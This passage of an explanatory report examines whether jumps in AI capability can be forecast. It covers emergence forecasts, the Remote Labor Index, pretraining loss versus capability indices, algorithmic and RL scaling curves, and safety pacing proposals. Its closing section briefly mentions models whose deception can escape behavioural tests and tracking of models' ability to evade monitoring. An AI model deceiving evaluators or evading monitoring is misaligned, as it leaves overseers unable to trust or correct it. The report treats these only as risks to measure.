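| Krajewski and colleagues, direct formula | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average | At least 5 points above chance |
| Hu and colleagues, neural network | 5 times, within one run | 2.0 points on average | Mixed, with no separate result for runs at chance |
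| Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Within 0.1 nats of the take-off | At or very near chance |

Snell and colleagues' method uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. They found that a fine-tuned model leaves chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that only has a few examples in its prompt. In other words, fine-tuning brings out the ability in weaker models. More examples move the take-off further towards weaker models, and the shift follows a regular pattern:

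loss at take-off = k × (log n)^a + c

Here n is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fine-tuned many checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted this curve to the results. They then extrapolated it to the few examples that fit in a prompt, to predict the loss at which a model without fine-tuning should start to improve at the task. They tested the prediction on versions with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

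The forecasts for all four tests fell within 0.1 nats of the true take-off. To see how early the method would have worked, the team removed the later checkpoints and tried again. It could forecast the take-off from models with 4.3 times less compute than necessary on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, three of the starting checkpoints had technically already taken off, though they scored under 3 percent, and one of the later forecasts failed while an earlier one succeeded.

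These results show that models scoring at chance can contain usable information about a coming rise in scores. But the margin for success, 0.1 nats of loss, was generous. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a compute-optimal model with 10 billion parameters by that much would take eight to nine times as much compute. A forecast could therefore count as successful even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the lead it claimed. Many of the main forecasts were well within the margin, so this weakens the claimed leads more than the method.

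Snell and colleagues also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS. Meta's largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. They predicted that performance would start to rise sharply in a model trained on the same data with about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this, because Meta did not train such a model. The method also requires examples of the task, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues acknowledge that high-stakes decisions may need a lead closer to the thousandfold one for GPT-4.

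Patel and colleagues look for early signs without fine-tuning. They give a model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top five guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still follow the solution step by step. Combinations of these measures ranked the 18 reasoning models with an average correlation of 0.81, but choosing the combination required benchmark scores from other tasks.

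Patel and colleagues applied the measures to models with as few as 4 million parameters to rank 25 collections of training text by how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on each would perform. They ordered more than 85 percent of the pairs correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Matching that accuracy with small models' benchmark scores took roughly 10,000 times more compute.

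They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through its training. On ten fairly easy tests, they used early checkpoints to forecast the model's final scores, after 18 times as much compute. The typical error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss on web text. On six harder benchmarks, they extrapolated only measures of how well the model followed expert solutions, and these improved smoothly. A developer could use such measures to see that a model is getting closer to an ability, but not to predict when it will start to solve the problems by itself.

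## Whether jumps between released models break the scaling laws

Forecasts based on loss rely on trends measured under fixed conditions. Most news of AI progress instead compares successive products, so its graphs show release dates or version numbers on the horizontal axis. A steep rise on such a graph may come from more compute, a better training recipe or a better way of running the model. None of these contradicts a scaling law, which describes how the loss changes when a developer changes the scale but keeps the recipe the same.

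### What a fair test needs

Developers rarely change only one thing between releases. A new model may be trained on different text, with a different network and more compute. It also goes through post-training, the stage after pretraining in which it learns to follow instructions and solve problems. Much of this is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Once released, the model may reason for longer before answering and use a better scaffold, the software that lets it run programs and open files.

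To show that a jump departs from a scaling law, a researcher would need models of several sizes, with some on each side of the jump. The models would have to be trained with the same recipe and known amounts of compute, then scored with the same metric under the same conditions. Training each size with several random seeds would also help, since a single run may be lucky. Commercial releases almost never meet these conditions, partly because most developers keep their compute and training data secret.

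### The Remote Labor Index

One of the steepest recent rises in scores is on a test of paid freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, such as architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and three human judges compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

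In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That is a rise from 6 successes to 99 on 240 projects, far too large to be sampling noise.

The automation rate can hide progress because a project counts only if it matches the professional's work. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46 percent of the agents' deliverables were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted files. Many had more than one fault, and fixing only one would not raise the rate. The judges also compared the agents with one another to give each an Elo rating, as in chess. The professionals' rating was set at 1,000, and the agents' ratings ranged from 411 to 509. Newer models generally ranked higher, although all of them had automation rates near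 zero.

A second way to look for hidden progress is to convert the automation rate to log-odds, the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks by assuming that each follows an S-shaped curve:

log-odds of success = slope × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty)

If this holds for the Remote Labor Index, a steady rise in capability would produce a steady rise in log-odds. The figure for July 2026 comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

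| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | −3.66 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | −1.67 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | −0.35 |

The automation rate rose by about 1.5 points a month in the first period and 6.4 in the second, roughly a fourfold increase in pace, but in log-odds the pace increased by only about half. A steady rise in log-odds over the 13 months would have taken the rate from 2.5 percent to 5.5, 11.8, 23.5 and 41.3 at equal intervals. Most of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the shape of this curve, though three data points are too few to establish that shape.

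The testing conditions also changed. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its work until it was good enough or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others, because Fable 5 costs more to run. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 percent under this setup, so Fable 5's lead over it probably reflects the model more than the tools. The rise from the previous record of 4.17 percent is harder to interpret because both the model and the setup were new. The effort setting also matters, since according to LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026), Fable 5.2 stands out only in its high-effort mode.

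Even switching from human judges to an automated one could have created a jump. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models' work agreed with people's. The automated judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25 percent.

The scores show that agents can now match a professional on about four in ten of these projects, when a year earlier they almost never could. But a score 16 times higher does not mean 16 times the ability, and it doesn't measure how the loss changed with compute. The score also isn't the share of remote work that AI could take over, because the test leaves out teamwork and projects that involve talking to a client. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met the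 standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Equal losses and unequal scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The table combines some of these losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of a capability index based on Ho and colleagues' method. The numbers come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

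| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss as one another but scored 130, 133 and 140. A law for pretraining loss could hold exactly and still fail to predict these gains, because they came after pretraining.

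The earlier finding that equal loss means equal ability came from models tested before post-training, so it doesn't extend to finished products like these.

OpenAI's data also contain a sudden change in the loss itself. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the loss against release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. It fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

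A bend in a graph against time can't show that the relationship between loss and compute has changed. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the bend appeared because OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used compute that had become available in the meantime. If so, models that would normally have been spread over the flat stretch arrived together. The measurements are also somewhat uncertain, because OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code and changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

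Capability indices do not show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR, an independent evaluator, hypothesize that models may differ in how well they use many output tokens. A loss measured one token at a time would not reflect that difference.

### How better algorithms move the curve

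Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling study and now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, ahead of compute. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations.

That is less than 2.6 times the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that 2.6 times the compute would lower the loss by only about 0.01 nats if the recipe stayed the same. But the statement may not cover the model with the record on the Remote Labor Index. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the word "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, including Fable, having used more.

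One way to describe a better algorithm is as a multiplier on compute. If a new recipe needs only a sixth of the compute to reach any given loss, then m = 6 in this formula:

L = E + K/(m × C)^γ

K is a constant, and γ is about 0.178 in the refitted Chinchilla formula. Multiplying C by 6 reduces the loss above the floor by 27 percent at every budget, since 6^−0.178 = 0.73. On logarithmic axes, the line moves sideways and keeps its slope.

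| Compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor, old recipe | Loss above the floor, new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 0.138 | 0.100 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 0.092 | 0.067 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 0.061 | 0.044 |

The values in each column fall smoothly. If a developer released a model from the old column and then one from the new column at the same compute, the improvement would look like a leap, but it would be the gap between two continuous curves.

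Ho and colleagues estimated the size of this shift for capability scores instead of loss. They first measured how quickly scores rise with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, where each generation has several sizes and one recipe. On average, the score rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72). At the frontier, scores were rising by another 0.297 units a year that compute did not explain. Producing that gain with compute alone would take:

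e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 times as much compute each year

Plausible values range from 1 to 50. The estimate is 4 from the Llama 2 models alone and 20 from the Llama 3.1 models. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 scores rose so slowly with compute.

Better training text accounts for part of the shift. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of about 1.9 a year. This is well below the estimate from Ho and colleagues, possibly because Patel and Han studied only pretraining.

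Some improvements help large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a mixture-of-experts design that is 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Such an improvement makes the curve steeper as well as shifting it, so an extrapolation from older models would be wrong, though the new curve would still be continuous. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant slope because they had too little data to test whether it changed.

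### Trends that speed up

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in how fast the capability scores of frontier models rose over time. They found one in April 2024, when the yearly gain increased from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But the method also detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

The timing roughly fits the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Epoch AI notes that developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer within the same few months. Progress sped up on three of the four measures it examined. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, perhaps because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions.

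A second speed-up came later at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI helping with the research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale RL for reasoning later than OpenAI, since OpenAI's pace doubled once in 2024 and Anthropic's once in late 2025. The commenter dprkay reads METR's graph as a jump with Anthropic's Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026).

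Outsiders can't easily choose between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. All of the explanations concern how fast developers improve their recipes and add compute. A scaling law doesn't predict either rate, so a doubling of the pace isn't evidence against it.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has scaling curves of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on measuring them. The horizontal axis is the compute spent on RL, and the vertical axis is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held out from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

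R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls the steepness. Suppose R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent and B is 1.

| RL compute | Success rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × C_mid | 20.4% | |
| 0.1 × C_mid | 23.6% | 3.2 points |
| C_mid | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
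| 10 × C_mid | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 100 × C_mid | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

Under Chinchilla's law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, but on this RL curve the gains in success rate first grow and then shrink. The curve predicts a 33-point jump in success rate if a developer increases its RL compute from a tenth of C_mid to ten times C_mid between two releases.

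The two kinds of curve are more alike near the ceiling. When C is much larger than C_mid, the remaining gap is approximately (A − R₀) × (C_mid/C)^B, which is a power law like the one for loss above the floor. The success curve is also S-shaped partly because a success rate can't go below 0 or above 100 percent.

Chinchilla's points are the final losses of many separately trained models, whereas an RL curve usually follows one model through further training. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe raised the RL curve's ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly a model approached it. With a stable recipe, they used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run to predict its performance at 100,000. That is a short extrapolation by pretraining standards, and the curve applies only to problems like those in training.

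RL could also cause a burst of progress that can't last. While RL takes up a small part of the training budget, a developer can increase it a hundredfold without adding much to the total cost. Once it takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

### What jumps mean for anticipating dangerous abilities

In many safety policies, the developer promises to add protections or stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, points out that such promises depend on accurate evaluations. They also depend on enough warning to prepare, and the different explanations of jumps imply different amounts of warning.

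If abilities appear at thresholds, a smooth loss curve is little reassurance. Ganguli and colleagues made this argument in 2022, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar one in response to OpenAI's new data. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. On this view, evaluators need to test every new model, and preferably its checkpoints during training, because the previous model's failures are weak evidence of what the next one can't do.

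If the scoring method hides gradual progress, better measurements can give evaluators earlier warning. A success rate near zero on a dangerous task would then be a reason to measure partial progress, as Mazeika and colleagues did with Elo scores. Forecasts can still miss gains from new methods. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' performance from inputs such as compute and release date. They warn that their forecasts may be too low because they leave out recent gains from giving models more compute when they answer.

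If success partly depends on the random seed, a safe result from one training run does not guarantee the same result from another run of the same recipe. Evaluators would have to test the exact model the developer intends to release. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes studying how mechanisms form during training as a possible way to forecast behaviour, since tests of behaviour alone can miss deception.

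If many small jumps add up to a smooth curve, the average loss may track a model's general strength but not any particular dangerous skill. This matters for Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects that it misses the gains from RL and that a limit on loss could push developers towards more RL, which may be riskier. As oaoage summarises his proposal, he would also track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

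Limits on compute have a related weakness. backslashN argues that agreements that rely on monitoring very large computing clusters could miss dangerous training runs if frontier models need fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

A cap on pretraining loss could itself cause a jump. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a cap but warn that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while it was in force. If regulators relaxed the cap or a company broke it, the company could apply those improvements all at once and return to something close to the original trend. To limit the build-up of unused improvements, Larsen, Lifland and Westover would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms.
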